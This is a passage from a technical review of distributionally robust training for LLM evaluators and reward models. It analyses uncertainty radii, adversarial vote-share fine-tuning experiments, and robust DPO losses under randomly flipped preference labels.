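With five votes and a radius of 0.25, the set contains $p^*$ in 84% of samples from $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ and 49% of samples from $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. These figures are sensitive to small changes in the radius because five votes can produce only a few different splits, and several common ones lie 0.245 from $p^*$. Reducing the radius to 0.24 would cut the coverage to 41% and 29%. With three votes, as in SummEval's expert ratings, a radius of 0.25 gives coverage of 51% and 18%.

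A radius meant to cover sampling noise should shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, as the noise does. The radius has to be about 0.51 with five votes, but only about 0.12 with a hundred, to contain $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ in at least 90% of samples. If 0.25 is right for five votes, this scaling gives 0.32 for three votes and 0.056 for a hundred.

Kuhn and colleagues, citing work by Jose Blanchet and Alexander Shapiro, explain that the effect of robustness depends on how fast the radius shrinks. If it shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{N}$, the robust solution soon behaves like ordinary training. If it shrinks at exactly $1/\sqrt{N}$, robustness adds a bias comparable in size to the sampling error, and this bias acts as a regularizer. If it shrinks more slowly or stays fixed, the shape of the set eventually matters more than the noise in the data.

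According to Hu and colleagues, a shrinking radius protects against chance fluctuations in a finite sample, while a fixed one protects against a real difference between training and test populations. They keep their own limit fixed and contrast this with work by Duchi, Namkoong and others, in which the limit shrinks as $1/N$. (That limit applies to a divergence, which behaves like a squared distance for small changes, so it matches a radius that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$.) Chen and colleagues use a fixed radius, although they give sampling noise as their main reason for the adversary. A fixed radius would make more sense as protection against an unrepresentative panel, whose error doesn't shrink as more of its members vote.

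This objective also differs from the standard theory, which uses one set for the whole dataset and shrinks it as training items are added. Here, each new item adds another set of the same size, and the adversary can shift the vote shares on all items in the same direction. Suppose the judge sees a thousand similar two-category items with five votes each, again from a population that divides 80–20. The average share over all 5,000 votes has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, but the adversary may shift the share on each divided item by almost 18 points, as if every panel had erred the same way. A constraint on the average shift across similar items would describe sampling noise better, though someone would have to decide which items are similar.

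Too large a radius keeps the guarantee valid but makes it less useful. For votes of $(0.8, 0.2)$, the exact KL solution first rises with the radius, reaching 0.843 at 0.28, where the set first includes a unanimous population. It then falls to 0.776 at a radius of 0.5 and 0.584 at 1. Beyond 1.13, the set contains every possible distribution, so the best prediction is an even split whatever the votes were. *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (2024) reports a similar drift in a different class of problems, where the minimum-regret decision moves toward the center of the feasible region as the radius grows.

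At the published radius of 0.25, the error from using too large a set depends heavily on the loss. Suppose a hundred people vote 80–20 and the population divides the same way. The KL solution of 0.827 is then 0.002 nats from the population, less than the 0.005 that sampling error alone would typically cause. The cross-entropy solution of 0.623 is 0.073 nats away. The fixed radius is therefore fairly harmless with an exact KL adversary, even with far more votes than it was meant for, but with a cross-entropy adversary it would waste most of the information in a large panel.

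Che and colleagues show that excessive caution can persist no matter how much data there is. In their model, the learner never rules out that the source is almost worthless, so the worst-case regret stays above zero even with unlimited signals. If the source is informative, the learner eventually finds the answer, but the error after $n$ signals shrinks like $e^{-C\sqrt{n}}$, whereas it would shrink exponentially in $n$ for someone who knew the source's quality.

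In practice, a developer can't use coverage to choose the radius, because coverage depends on the unknown $p^*$. The developer could instead set the radius to $c/\sqrt{N}$ for each item and choose the $c$ that gives the judge the lowest cross-entropy on fresh votes for validation items. The options can include $c = 0$, which is the right choice if the judge already averages out the noise.

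## Experimental results for adversarially trained evaluators

Chen and colleagues' experiments show a large benefit from training on vote shares instead of majority labels. Adding the adversary helps little on sentence pairs and more on summaries and chatbot comparisons. It's much less clear that this extra improvement comes from protection against sampling noise, because nobody has compared the same judge with and without the adversary on items with many fresh votes.

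### What matching the votes achieved

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on SNLI, MNLI, SummEval and MT-Bench. They drew 10,000 pairs from MNLI to match the size of SNLI, and treated each of SummEval's four criteria (fluency, coherence, consistency and relevance) as a separate item, which gave 5,104 items. They held out a fifth of each dataset for testing. They measured the KL divergence from the test votes to the judge's prediction. They also measured accuracy, which is the share of items on which the judge's most probable answer is the majority label.

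With Qwen, the full method reached a divergence of 0.31 on SNLI and 0.23 on MNLI, compared with 0.72 and 0.74 for training on majority labels. Accuracy on MNLI hardly differed (89.0% and 89.2%), and with 2,000 test pairs the standard error of each accuracy figure is about 0.7 percentage points. The table gives the divergence for each version of the training, with accuracy in brackets.

| Training | Qwen, MNLI | Llama, MNLI | Qwen, SummEval | Llama, SummEval |
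|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 (83.5%) | 0.67 (70.5%) | 4.94 (22.7%) | 3.60 (29.5%) |
| Majority labels | 0.74 (89.2%) | 0.66 (89.2%) | 0.74 (45.8%) | 0.59 (45.9%) |
| Full method | 0.23 (89.0%) | 0.26 (89.2%) | 0.52 (46.6%) | 0.51 (47.8%) |
| Full method without the adversary | 0.25 (89.0%) | 0.32 (89.6%) | 0.64 (46.6%) | 0.62 (45.9%) |
| Full method without the majority label | 0.23 (89.0%) | 0.33 (88.7%) | 0.54 (46.0%) | 0.58 (48.0%) |
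| Full method without the vote shares | 0.78 (88.4%) | 0.65 (89.2%) | 0.75 (45.8%) | 0.65 (45.4%) |

Llama's results on MNLI show that accuracy is a weak indicator of the quality of a predicted distribution. Training on majority labels raised its accuracy by almost 19 points but left its divergence unchanged, evidently because the judge chose better labels but became overconfident in them, and the two effects canceled out.

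Other experiments also show a benefit from matching the votes. Kohli repeated the ChaosNLI comparison with a version of DeBERTa that had no earlier training on sentence pairs. Soft labels reduced its divergence from 0.387 to 0.208 and raised its accuracy from 68.4% to 73.9%. Singh and colleagues, who averaged over ten runs, also found that soft labels significantly improved accuracy on ChaosNLI.

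### The adversary's share

On MNLI, the full method reduced the divergence by 0.51 for Qwen and 0.40 for Llama compared with majority labels. Without the adversary, these reductions were smaller by 0.02 and 0.06, respectively. Most of the improvement therefore comes from matching the votes, which needs no adversary.

These small differences could still matter because every score includes the noise term from the test votes. With five votes, that term is about 0.11 nats on an item where 95% of the population agrees and 0.21 where 80% does. A judge that scores 0.23 may be within about 0.1 of the lowest possible score, so a further reduction of 0.02 could be a fair part of the improvement still available.

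On SummEval, the adversary accounts for more of the improvement. Removing it raised Qwen's divergence from 0.52 to 0.64, an increase equal to over half of the full method's lead of 0.22. Llama's divergence rose from 0.51 to 0.62, which is worse than the 0.59 it got from majority labels alone. This is odd, because a loss that gives four-fifths of its weight to the vote shares should fit votes better than one that leaves them out. Something may have gone wrong in the run without the adversary, in which case the comparison overstates the adversary's benefit.

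The comparison also fixes the weight $\alpha$ at 0.8 in both versions, although the adversary raises the effective weight on the votes. A fairer comparison would tune $\alpha$ separately for each version.

The table also omits the simplest alternative, training on vote shares with neither the majority label nor the adversary. For Llama on MNLI, removing the adversary gave 0.32 and removing the majority label gave 0.33, compared with 0.26 for the full method. The two components may bias the judge in opposite directions and roughly cancel, which would explain these results. If so, a judge trained without either might do as well as the full method.

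### How much the results vary by chance

Chen and colleagues report one number for each condition and don't mention repeated runs, but the second and last rows of their table are close to a repeat. Without the vote shares, the loss no longer includes the altered distribution $p'$, so the adversary has nothing to act on and the method reduces to ordinary training on majority labels. The loss may still be multiplied by 0.2, but the AdamW optimizer rescales gradients, so a constant factor should make little difference. The two rows should therefore agree apart from chance. They differ by 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.06.

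Differences of that size would obscure the adversary's effect on MNLI, but they are probably larger than the variation among judges trained on soft labels. A judge trained on majority labels gives very low probabilities to the losing answers, and a small change in a very low probability can change the divergence a lot. In Kohli's comparison, the divergence varied by about ±0.064 across five runs with majority labels and by only ±0.007 with soft labels. If LLM judges behave similarly, the differences of 0.11 and 0.12 on SummEval are too large to be due to chance.

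The differences for Qwen on sentence pairs are less reliable. On MNLI, the table lists 0.23 for the full method and 0.25 without the adversary, but Chen and colleagues report 0.243 and 0.271 in a separate experiment with the same settings. These shifts of 0.01 to 0.02 between experiments are about as large as the adversary's effect. On SNLI, the second experiment gives 0.324 for the full method and 0.334 without the adversary, a difference of only 0.01.

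The SummEval results have a different problem. Chen and colleagues mention both experts and crowd workers but don't say whose ratings went into the vote shares. The low accuracy suggests that they included the crowd's. Lyu and colleagues found that about 85% of the expert ratings for consistency and fluency are fives. A summary lacks an expert majority for 5 only if at least two of its three experts chose another score, so at least 77% of summaries must have that majority. If the four criteria are equally common in the data, a judge that always answered 5 on consistency and fluency would get about 39% of all items right from those two criteria alone. The trained judges got 46% to 48% right. If only expert votes were used, a trained judge that did no better than always answering 5 on consistency and fluency would have to be right on less than 20% of the coherence and relevance items, which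 is worse than guessing at random among five scores.

If crowd ratings did dominate, many of the vote shares came from the copied ratings described earlier. A better fit to those vote shares is little evidence of how the judge handles genuine sampling noise.

The data split also matters. SummEval has 16 summaries of each news article, and each summary appears once for every criterion. Chen and colleagues don't say whether they kept related items together. If the split was purely random, a judge could train on the fluency votes for a summary and then be tested on the consistency votes for the same summary. Memorizing votes might then raise the test score, even though the adversary is meant to make memorizing lower it.

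### The weight and the radius

Chen and colleagues varied the weight $\alpha$ and the radius together for Qwen on all four datasets. Increasing $\alpha$ from 0 to about 0.8 consistently reduced the divergence. They call the change from 0.8 to 1 a "noticeable performance decline", but the table shows a much smaller effect for the same model. Removing the majority label left Qwen's divergence at 0.23 on MNLI and raised it from 0.52 to 0.54 on SummEval. The majority label seems to have helped Llama more, by 0.07 on both datasets.

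Training with a radius of zero, meaning no adversary, "commonly" gave the worst results. Larger radii generally did better, with diminishing returns that were clearest on MNLI. The short inner search may explain part of the diminishing returns. When the judge is already close to the votes, five steps of 0.05 often don't move the target as far as 0.25, or even 0.10. For example, with votes of (0.6, 0.4) and a prediction of (0.65, 0.35), the target moves less than 0.05, so every nonzero radius in the experiment gives nearly the same training. A larger radius with a better search could give quite different results.

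Choosing the radius on the test items, as Chen and colleagues may have done, would also favor the adversary. If the six radii were equally good and each score varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of six would score about 0.025 above average on a single dataset. Since they used one radius for all four datasets, the average advantage would be roughly half that. This bias is too small to explain the SummEval result but is about the size of the effect on SNLI. Scores generally improved with larger radii, which is some evidence against a pure selection effect, but it's hard to say how strong that evidence is without the spread across runs.

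### Adding noise to the test votes

Chen and colleagues claim "strong robustness" for the method in the abstract of the NeurIPS version. Their evidence is an experiment in which they added random perturbations of size $\delta$, ranging from 0 to 0.25, to the vote shares of the test items and measured each judge's divergence from the perturbed shares. The full method had the lowest divergence at every $\delta$ on all four datasets. They conclude that adversarial training helps the judge align with all plausible distributions in the perturbation set.

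What matters for robustness is whether the adversary's advantage grows with the noise. It hardly changed:

| Dataset (Qwen) | Without the adversary, $\delta = 0$ | Full method, $\delta = 0$ | Advantage at $\delta = 0$ | Advantage at $\delta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.334 | 0.324 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| MNLI | 0.271 | 0.243 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| SummEval | 0.639 | 0.525 | 0.114 | 0.123 |
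| MT-Bench | 0.831 | 0.675 | 0.156 | 0.157 |

Almost any two judges would give this result. Let $e$ be the perturbation added to an item's votes $p$, and let $q^A$ and $q^B$ be the two judges' predictions. Both divergences contain the same entropy term, $-H(p + e)$, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p+e \parallel q^A) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p+e \parallel q^B) = \sum_i (p_i + e_i) \ln\frac{q^B_i}{q^A_i}.$$

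If the perturbations average to zero, every term containing $e_i$ also averages to zero, so the expected difference is the same as it would be without noise. This holds for any judges, regardless of their training.

For example, if the votes split (0.6, 0.4), a judge that predicts (0.6, 0.4) has a divergence of 0, and one that predicts (0.8, 0.2) has a divergence of 0.105. If noise moves the first share up or down by 0.1 with equal probability, the average divergences rise to 0.021 and 0.126, so the difference is still 0.105. Both rise by the same amount because noisy votes are, on average, less evenly spread than the original votes.

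Chen and colleagues don't say how they kept the altered shares between 0 and 1. Any such adjustment can only move a unanimous vote toward disagreement, so the noise on those items can't average to zero. That could account for small changes in the advantage, such as the one on SummEval. But the judge trained on majority labels, which has no protection against noise, also stayed about as far behind the full method as noise increased. On SummEval, it was 0.218 behind without noise and 0.224 behind with the most noise.

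Random perturbations can't test whether a judge is robust to adversarial ones. A better test would find the worst distribution within the perturbation radius for each judge separately, then compare the judges' divergences from those distributions. This would require a search that reliably finds the maximum divergence, but no new human votes. It would show whether training achieved its stated objective, but not whether the judge's predictions moved closer to the population's preferences.

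### The unexplained gain on MT-Bench

The adversary had its largest effect on MT-Bench, and this effect is also the hardest to explain. Qwen scored 0.831 without the adversary, almost the same as the 0.833 it got from majority labels, but only 0.675 with it.

The first two numbers would make sense if nearly every comparison had only one vote, since the vote shares and the majority label would then be identical. But single votes may not be that common. LMSYS (2023), the research group that built MT-Bench, released about 3,300 expert votes on the answers of six models to 80 questions. Wang and colleagues count 961 comparisons with several human judgments. Those must account for at least 1,922 of the votes, which leaves at most about 1,380 comparisons with a single vote, or 59% of all comparisons. Unless the comparisons with several votes were mostly unanimous, soft labels should have made a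 difference of more than 0.002. Perhaps Chen and colleagues treated each vote as a separate item, which would have made every training target a single label.

Either way, the adversary could change the targets very little. Under the published equations, it cannot change the target for a unanimous vote, and a single vote is always unanimous. If every target had been a single label, training with the adversary would have been identical to training on majority labels, and the two scores could have differed only by chance.

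One possible explanation is that the program doesn't follow the equations exactly. If it replaced zero shares with a small constant, the adversary could soften a unanimous target once the judge became confident enough. This would act like label smoothing that starts only when the judge is overconfident. The effect would be strongest on a dataset like MT-Bench, which has few divided votes to limit the judge's confidence. On SNLI and MNLI, divided items already limit it somewhat, which would fit the smaller gains there.

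A modest drop in confidence would be enough to lower a judge's average divergence. Suppose a judge chooses between two answers, agrees with a single voter 70% of the time and always gives its choice the same probability. Lowering that probability from 0.925 to 0.84 reduces the average divergence from 0.83 to 0.67, although the judge is no more accurate and has learned nothing more about what people prefer. For comparison, a radius of 0.25 allows the winner's share of a unanimous two-way vote to fall no lower than 0.823.

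The adversary could also have had its effect through the comparisons on which people disagreed. When the judge is confident but the vote is divided, the inner search makes the correction several times stronger, and because parameters are shared, this could make the judge more cautious on other items too. However, without the adversary, the same divided votes produced an improvement of only 0.002. Three or four times that is at most 0.008, far below 0.156.

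Chance in the choice of test items is a poor explanation for the difference of 0.156 between the two judges. If Chen and colleagues merged the votes on each comparison, the test set had fewer than 500 comparisons, and the standard error of the difference would be about 0.02 in the two-answer example. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because the MT-Bench scores look like those of overconfident judges, whose scores vary the most. Still, 0.156 is more than twice the largest difference between the two near-identical runs in the first table.

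Smoothing seems the most plausible of these explanations, but this is a guess, since nobody outside the project has seen the code. It would help to record how many training targets moved and how far, and to compare the results with those of a judge trained using ordinary label smoothing of the same average strength. If that judge also reached about 0.675, the worst-case search would be unnecessary on this dataset.

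### An independent re-implementation

Lyu and colleagues reimplemented the method and compared it with their own, which corrects a judge's internal representations without changing its parameters. They tested on 14 benchmarks, with three runs each, using Qwen2.5-7B as the main judge. They kept related items in the same split, so no article, conversation or prompt appeared in both training and test data.

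They also changed the training schedule, which had always stopped after two epochs. They trained for up to 20 epochs on the smallest datasets and, for every dataset, kept the version of the judge that did best on validation items. The new schedule should protect better against memorized votes, and it may reduce how much the adversary can help.

Their main measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance. With $m$ for the midpoint between the votes $p$ and the prediction $q$, it is

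$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \parallel m)}, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q).$$

It is zero for a perfect match and never exceeds 0.83, even when the judge gives zero probability to an answer that someone chose.

| Method | Mean distance, 14 benchmarks | Distance on ChaosNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 0.565 | 0.371 |
| Best output calibrator | 0.377 | 0.214 |
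| Lyu and colleagues' method | 0.352 | 0.198 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 0.338 | 0.184 |

The output calibrator is a small formula, fitted to human votes, that adjusts the judge's probabilities after the judge produces them. Adversarial fine-tuning had a lower distance than Lyu and colleagues' method on 13 of the 14 benchmarks. It also ranked responses better. Across the 11 benchmarks with ordered ratings, the rank correlation between the judge's expected score and the average human rating rose from 0.449 to 0.630 with Qwen, and from 0.342 to 0.634 with Llama. This is good evidence that the method as a whole works outside the original project and without SummEval's copied crowd ratings.

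Like the Wasserstein distance, the Jensen–Shannon distance isn't a proper scoring rule, and it can reward overconfidence on the many benchmarks here that have about three ratings per item. If 90% of people would choose the first of two answers and three of them vote, the correct forecast of 90% has an average distance of 0.20 from the vote shares, but a forecast of 100% has an average distance of only 0.10. Fortunately, Lyu and colleagues also computed the KL divergence for one run, and adversarial fine-tuning again beat their own method on 13 of 14 benchmarks, significantly on eight.

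The improvement over the untrained judge wasn't uniform. On HelpSteer2, every training method worsened 71% to 84% of predictions in the quarter of items that the untrained judge had predicted best. Some of this is a selection effect, since an item can land in the best quarter because its few votes happened to match the prediction. But a developer shouldn't assume that fine-tuning preserves good predictions.

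ChaosNLI is the most informative benchmark for the sampling problem. Lyu and colleagues trained on 17,986 SNLI and MNLI items with five votes each and tested on 3,113 ChaosNLI items with a hundred votes each. They removed every training item that shared a first sentence with ChaosNLI. With a hundred votes per item, the test comes close to measuring distance from the population. The adversarially fine-tuned judge had a distance of 0.184, with a standard deviation of 0.008 across the three runs. A judge trained on five votes per item can thus get closer to the judgments of a hundred people than it would with calibration alone, even though the original voters had only a narrow majority on every test item.

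However, Lyu and colleagues never trained this judge without the adversary, so vote matching alone might have achieved the same distance. They fine-tuned two encoders on the same ChaosNLI training items without an adversary, but those models differ from the judge in size, architecture and loss, so they are a poor substitute for that comparison.

The results with less training data are more mixed. Lyu and colleagues repeated the training with 100 items on three benchmarks and 1,000 items on one. They evaluated the results with proper scores computed on individual ratings, where lower scores are better.

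| Benchmark and training items | Untrained | Output calibrator | Lyu and colleagues' method | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLASK, 100 | 0.960 | 0.557 | 0.566 | 0.575 |
| SummEval coherence, 100 | 1.095 | 0.611 | 0.576 | 0.602 |
| DynaSent, 100 | 0.728 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.510 |
| DynaSent, 1,000 | 0.728 | 0.491 | 0.482 | 0.451 |

FLASK contains ratings of chatbot responses, and DynaSent contains judgments of whether a sentence is positive or negative. With 1,000 items, adversarial fine-tuning was clearly ahead, but with 100 it was never the best method, and the calibrator beat it on two of the three benchmarks. The calibrator also did better when Lyu and colleagues trained on one benchmark and tested on another (0.732, compared with 0.786 for adversarial fine-tuning). The adversary doesn't seem to make fine-tuning especially data-efficient. However, this experiment reduced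 the number of items, not the number of votes per item, and Chen and colleagues designed the adversary for a shortage of votes.

### The comparison that is missing

A direct test would train the same judge with and without the adversary on items with a few votes each, score both versions against many fresh votes on other items, and repeat the training several times. No published study appears to have done this. Three come close:

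| Study | With and without the adversary | Votes per training item | Votes per test item | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | 5 on SNLI and MNLI | 5 on SNLI and MNLI | No repeats reported |
| Lyu and colleagues, ChaosNLI | With only | 5 | 100 | 3 |
| Kohli, ChaosNLI | Without only | 3 to 100 | 100 | 25 per number of votes |

*Learning from Noisy Labels via Conditional Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) also combines a worst-case objective with labels from several annotators, and varies the number of annotators. But it assumes each item has one true label and tries to recover it, so its results don't show whether a robust objective helps a model predict how people's judgments are split.

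If Kohli's results carry over to LLM judges, undoing the sampling noise in five-vote labels would gain only the 0.014 nats mentioned earlier. The adversary's gains on SummEval and MT-Bench were about ten times as large, so most of them probably came from something else, such as lower confidence. The gains on SNLI and MNLI are closer to the expected size, but they are also the easiest to explain by chance.

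An effect of 0.014 should be detectable with ten runs of each version. For similar distributions, the squared Jensen–Shannon distance is about a quarter of the KL divergence, so the variation among Lyu and colleagues' three ChaosNLI runs corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.012 nats. With ten runs of each version, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.005.

The experiment would need little computing time. One of the paper's ChaosNLI runs took 111 minutes on a single RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card, so 20 runs would take about 37 hours. The data already exist, and setting the radius to zero turns the adversary off. Adding a version with label smoothing would take about 18 more hours and would show whether a worst-case target matters or whether any softer target would do.

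## Robust training on single votes and on groups of annotators

Most preference data contain one vote per pair of answers, so the vote shares are (1, 0), and the published inner search does not change them. Robust methods for such data instead adjust the assumed reliability of each vote or the weight of each pair in training. Most of this work concerns reward models and direct preference optimization (DPO), but the formulas also apply to LLM judges.

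### Reward models and DPO as evaluators

A reward model reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a number $r(x, y)$. Developers usually train it with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}.$$

The margin $m$ is the reward of the answer that won the vote minus the reward of the other answer. The loss for the pair is $\ell(m) = -\ln \sigma(m)$.

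DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a text-writing model on the same pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the same loss with an implicit reward,

$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a fixed reference model, usually the same model before DPO, and $\beta$ sets the scale. An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made it more likely, so a DPO model can also rank answers. For an LLM judge that chooses between A and B, the margin is the logit of the label that won the vote minus the logit of the other.

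Each training step pushes the margin $m$ up in proportion to $\sigma(-m)$, the probability that the model assigns to the losing answer. The push shrinks as the model becomes more confident but never reaches zero. A model that recognizes a particular pair can therefore keep raising its margin, even if the vote was an accident.

### Softened labels

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in a 2023 note, assumes that each vote has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong and trains partly on the opposite vote:

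$$(1 - \varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m).$$

This is label smoothing for a pair. The push becomes $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$, which is zero at $\sigma(m) = 1 - \varepsilon$, so training on a single pair stops there. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a model that memorizes the vote predicts 0.9 instead of approaching 1.

An adversary that can alter the vote leads to nearly the same loss. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, give each pair its own set of label distributions, within which the adversary may move a share $\rho$ of the probability to the other answer. Because $\ell(-m) - \ell(m) = m$, the worst case for a single vote is

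$$\ell(m) + \rho \max(m, 0).$$

When the model's prediction matches the vote, this equals the conservative loss with $\varepsilon = \rho$. When it doesn't match, the original vote is already the worst label, so the adversary does not change it. This is the two-answer form of the penalty that Goibert and Dohmatob derived for image classifiers.

The shape of the uncertainty set affects how far the adversary can shift each preference. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a chi-squared ball around each pair's preference probability $q$. Under the usual definition of that divergence, the adversary can move the probability by at most $\sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}$. A radius $\rho$ that allows a shift of 0.10 at $q = 0.5$ allows 0.06 at $q = 0.9$ and none at $q = 1$. A single vote sets $q$ to 0 or 1, which the adversary again cannot change, so the method needs a probability for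 each pair. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) applies this method where an LLM annotator compares candidate reward functions for allocating health resources. The annotator's preferences are unreliable because it has to guess what each function would lead to in practice.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Softening protects against memorization, but it biases the average prediction toward an even split. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, designed a loss without this bias for votes that flip at random with a known probability $\varepsilon$ below one half:

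$$\hat\ell(m) = \frac{(1 - \varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}.$$

The only change to the numerator is the minus sign. To see why it works, let $m$ be the margin for the correct vote. The data contain that vote with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and the opposite one with probability $\varepsilon$, so the average numerator is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(m) - \varepsilon\ell(-m)\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-m) - \varepsilon\ell(m)\big] = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\ell(m).$$

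Dividing by $1 - 2\varepsilon$ gives the loss on clean votes. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $m = 2$, the clean loss is 0.127. The corrected loss is $-0.123$ if the recorded vote is right and 2.377 if it is flipped. Their average, weighted 90 to 10, is again 0.127.

The negative value points to a weakness. The push is now $\sigma(-m) + \varepsilon/(1 - 2\varepsilon)$, which always exceeds $\varepsilon/(1 - 2\varepsilon)$ (0.125 in this example), so a model that memorizes the pair can lower its loss without limit by raising the margin. The correction is right on average over many similar pairs, but memorization prevents that averaging.

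The correction also requires more data. Chowdhury and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of models, that it takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs to reach a given quality with noisy votes as with clean ones. At a flip rate $\varepsilon$ of 10%, that is 1.6 times as many pairs, and at 40% it is 25 times as many.

A flipped vote differs from a sincere minority vote, which ordinary training already handles without bias. If 80% of people prefer A, treating the votes for B as flips, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, would change the learned preference from 0.8 to $(0.8 - 0.2)/0.6 = 1$ and erase the disagreement.

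*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested ordinary training on labels with this kind of noise. It sampled 300,000 labels once from a Bradley–Terry model and kept them fixed, and 33.6% differed from the noiseless labels. The relationship it had found with noiseless labels had the same shape with the noisy ones, but the fit was slightly looser. The paper suggests that averaging out the noise takes more samples.

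### Reweighting pairs

A third approach leaves the votes alone and changes how much each pair counts. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, let an adversary choose the worst distribution of prompts, answers and votes near the training data. If KL divergence measures the distance, the worst case gives pair $i$ a weight proportional to

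$$e^{\ell_i / \tau},$$

where a smaller $\tau$ means a stronger adversary. Pairs with a high loss count most.

Their second version uses the Wasserstein distance, so the adversary can also move the data points themselves. Xu and colleagues approximate it by adding a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\rho \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n} \sum_i \lVert \nabla_z \ell_i \rVert^2}.$$

The gradient is with respect to the input $z$, so the penalty is large when a small change to the input would change the loss a lot. By the chain rule, this gradient contains the factor $\sigma(-m_i)$. If the margins are equally sensitive to the input, the pairs on which the model disagrees with the vote therefore also contribute most to the penalty.

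Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, also say that their method, Dr. DPO, optimizes against worst-case pairs. Their loss is

$$-\beta' \ln \Big( \tfrac{1}{n} \sum_i e^{-\ell_i/\beta'} \Big),$$

and its weights are proportional to $e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}$. The minus sign reverses the preference, so pairs with a *low* loss count most. The reversal comes from their objective, which maximizes the expected log-likelihood, $\ln \sigma(m) = -\ell(m)$, over the nearby distributions. Maximizing the log-likelihood is the same as minimizing the loss, so the method uses the best case in the set.

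Their example confirms this. Two pairs have log-likelihoods of $-0.1$ and $-1.0$, and the second has a flipped label. With $\beta' = 0.1$, the weights are about 2 and 0, and the total loss falls from 1.1 to 0.2. A worst-case weighting could never lower the loss. For the same reason, their upper-bound theorem bounds the log-likelihood from above and therefore the loss from below, so it does not rule out a high loss.

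The table compares the push on a pair where the model agrees with the vote ($m = 2$), one where it is undecided and one where it disagrees ($m = -2$). The weights average 1 over the three pairs. The last column gives the prediction a model would learn from many pairs it can't tell apart if 80% of the votes favor A. These are original calculations.

| Method | Agrees | Undecided | Disagrees | Learned probability of A |
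|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Softened labels, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Flip correction, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 0.24 | 0.63 | 1.01 | 0.88 |
| Wu and colleagues, $\beta' = 1$ | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Xu and colleagues, KL, $\tau = 1$ | 0.04 | 0.26 | 1.92 | 0.67 |

Softened labels and the flip correction respond to the same assumed noise in opposite ways. In ordinary training, the disagreeing pair's gradient is 7 times as large as the agreeing pair's. Softening raises this ratio to about 41, while the correction lowers it to 4. Xu and colleagues' weights raise it to 55, and Wu and colleagues' method makes the two gradients equal.

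The last column matters most for a judge that has to predict how votes split. Xu and colleagues' KL weights multiply the log-odds of the vote share by $\tau/(1+\tau)$, which pulls the prediction toward an even split. Wu and colleagues' weights multiply them by $\beta'/(\beta'-1)$ if $\beta'$ is above 1. With $\beta' = 2$, an 80% vote share becomes a prediction of 94%. At $\beta' = 1$, their recommended default, the model learns to predict the majority answer with certainty.

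Over the whole dataset, that default amounts to minimizing the average of $\sigma(-m)$, which is a symmetric loss, meaning its values at $m$ and $-m$ always add up to the same number. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) builds on earlier results that such losses resist symmetric noise. Random flips only rescale a symmetric loss and add a constant, so the best model stays the same and training doesn't require knowing the flip rate. But a sincere minority's votes cancel out in the same way, so a judge trained with this loss can pick the right winner and still report useless probabilities.

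### Experiments with flipped votes

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 conversations after flipping up to 40% of the votes at random. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward, so it measures how well the model evaluates answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the one people had chosen in the dataset. All figures are percentages.

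| Method | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 20% flipped | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 61.3 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| Conservative DPO | 63.5 | 61.5 | 55.3 | 51.5 | 45.7 |
| Flip correction | 64.4 | 62.5 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Wu and colleagues | 66.2 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Favoring low-loss pairs gave the best accuracy at every flip rate. Its advantage was already 2.6 points without added flips, compared with 3.6 points when 40% of the votes were flipped. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the original votes contain errors, but sincere minority votes could produce the same pattern, because accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher reward. The win rates are harder to believe, because two of the methods scored higher with 40% of the votes flipped than with no added flips. Flipping votes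 should not improve a model's answers.

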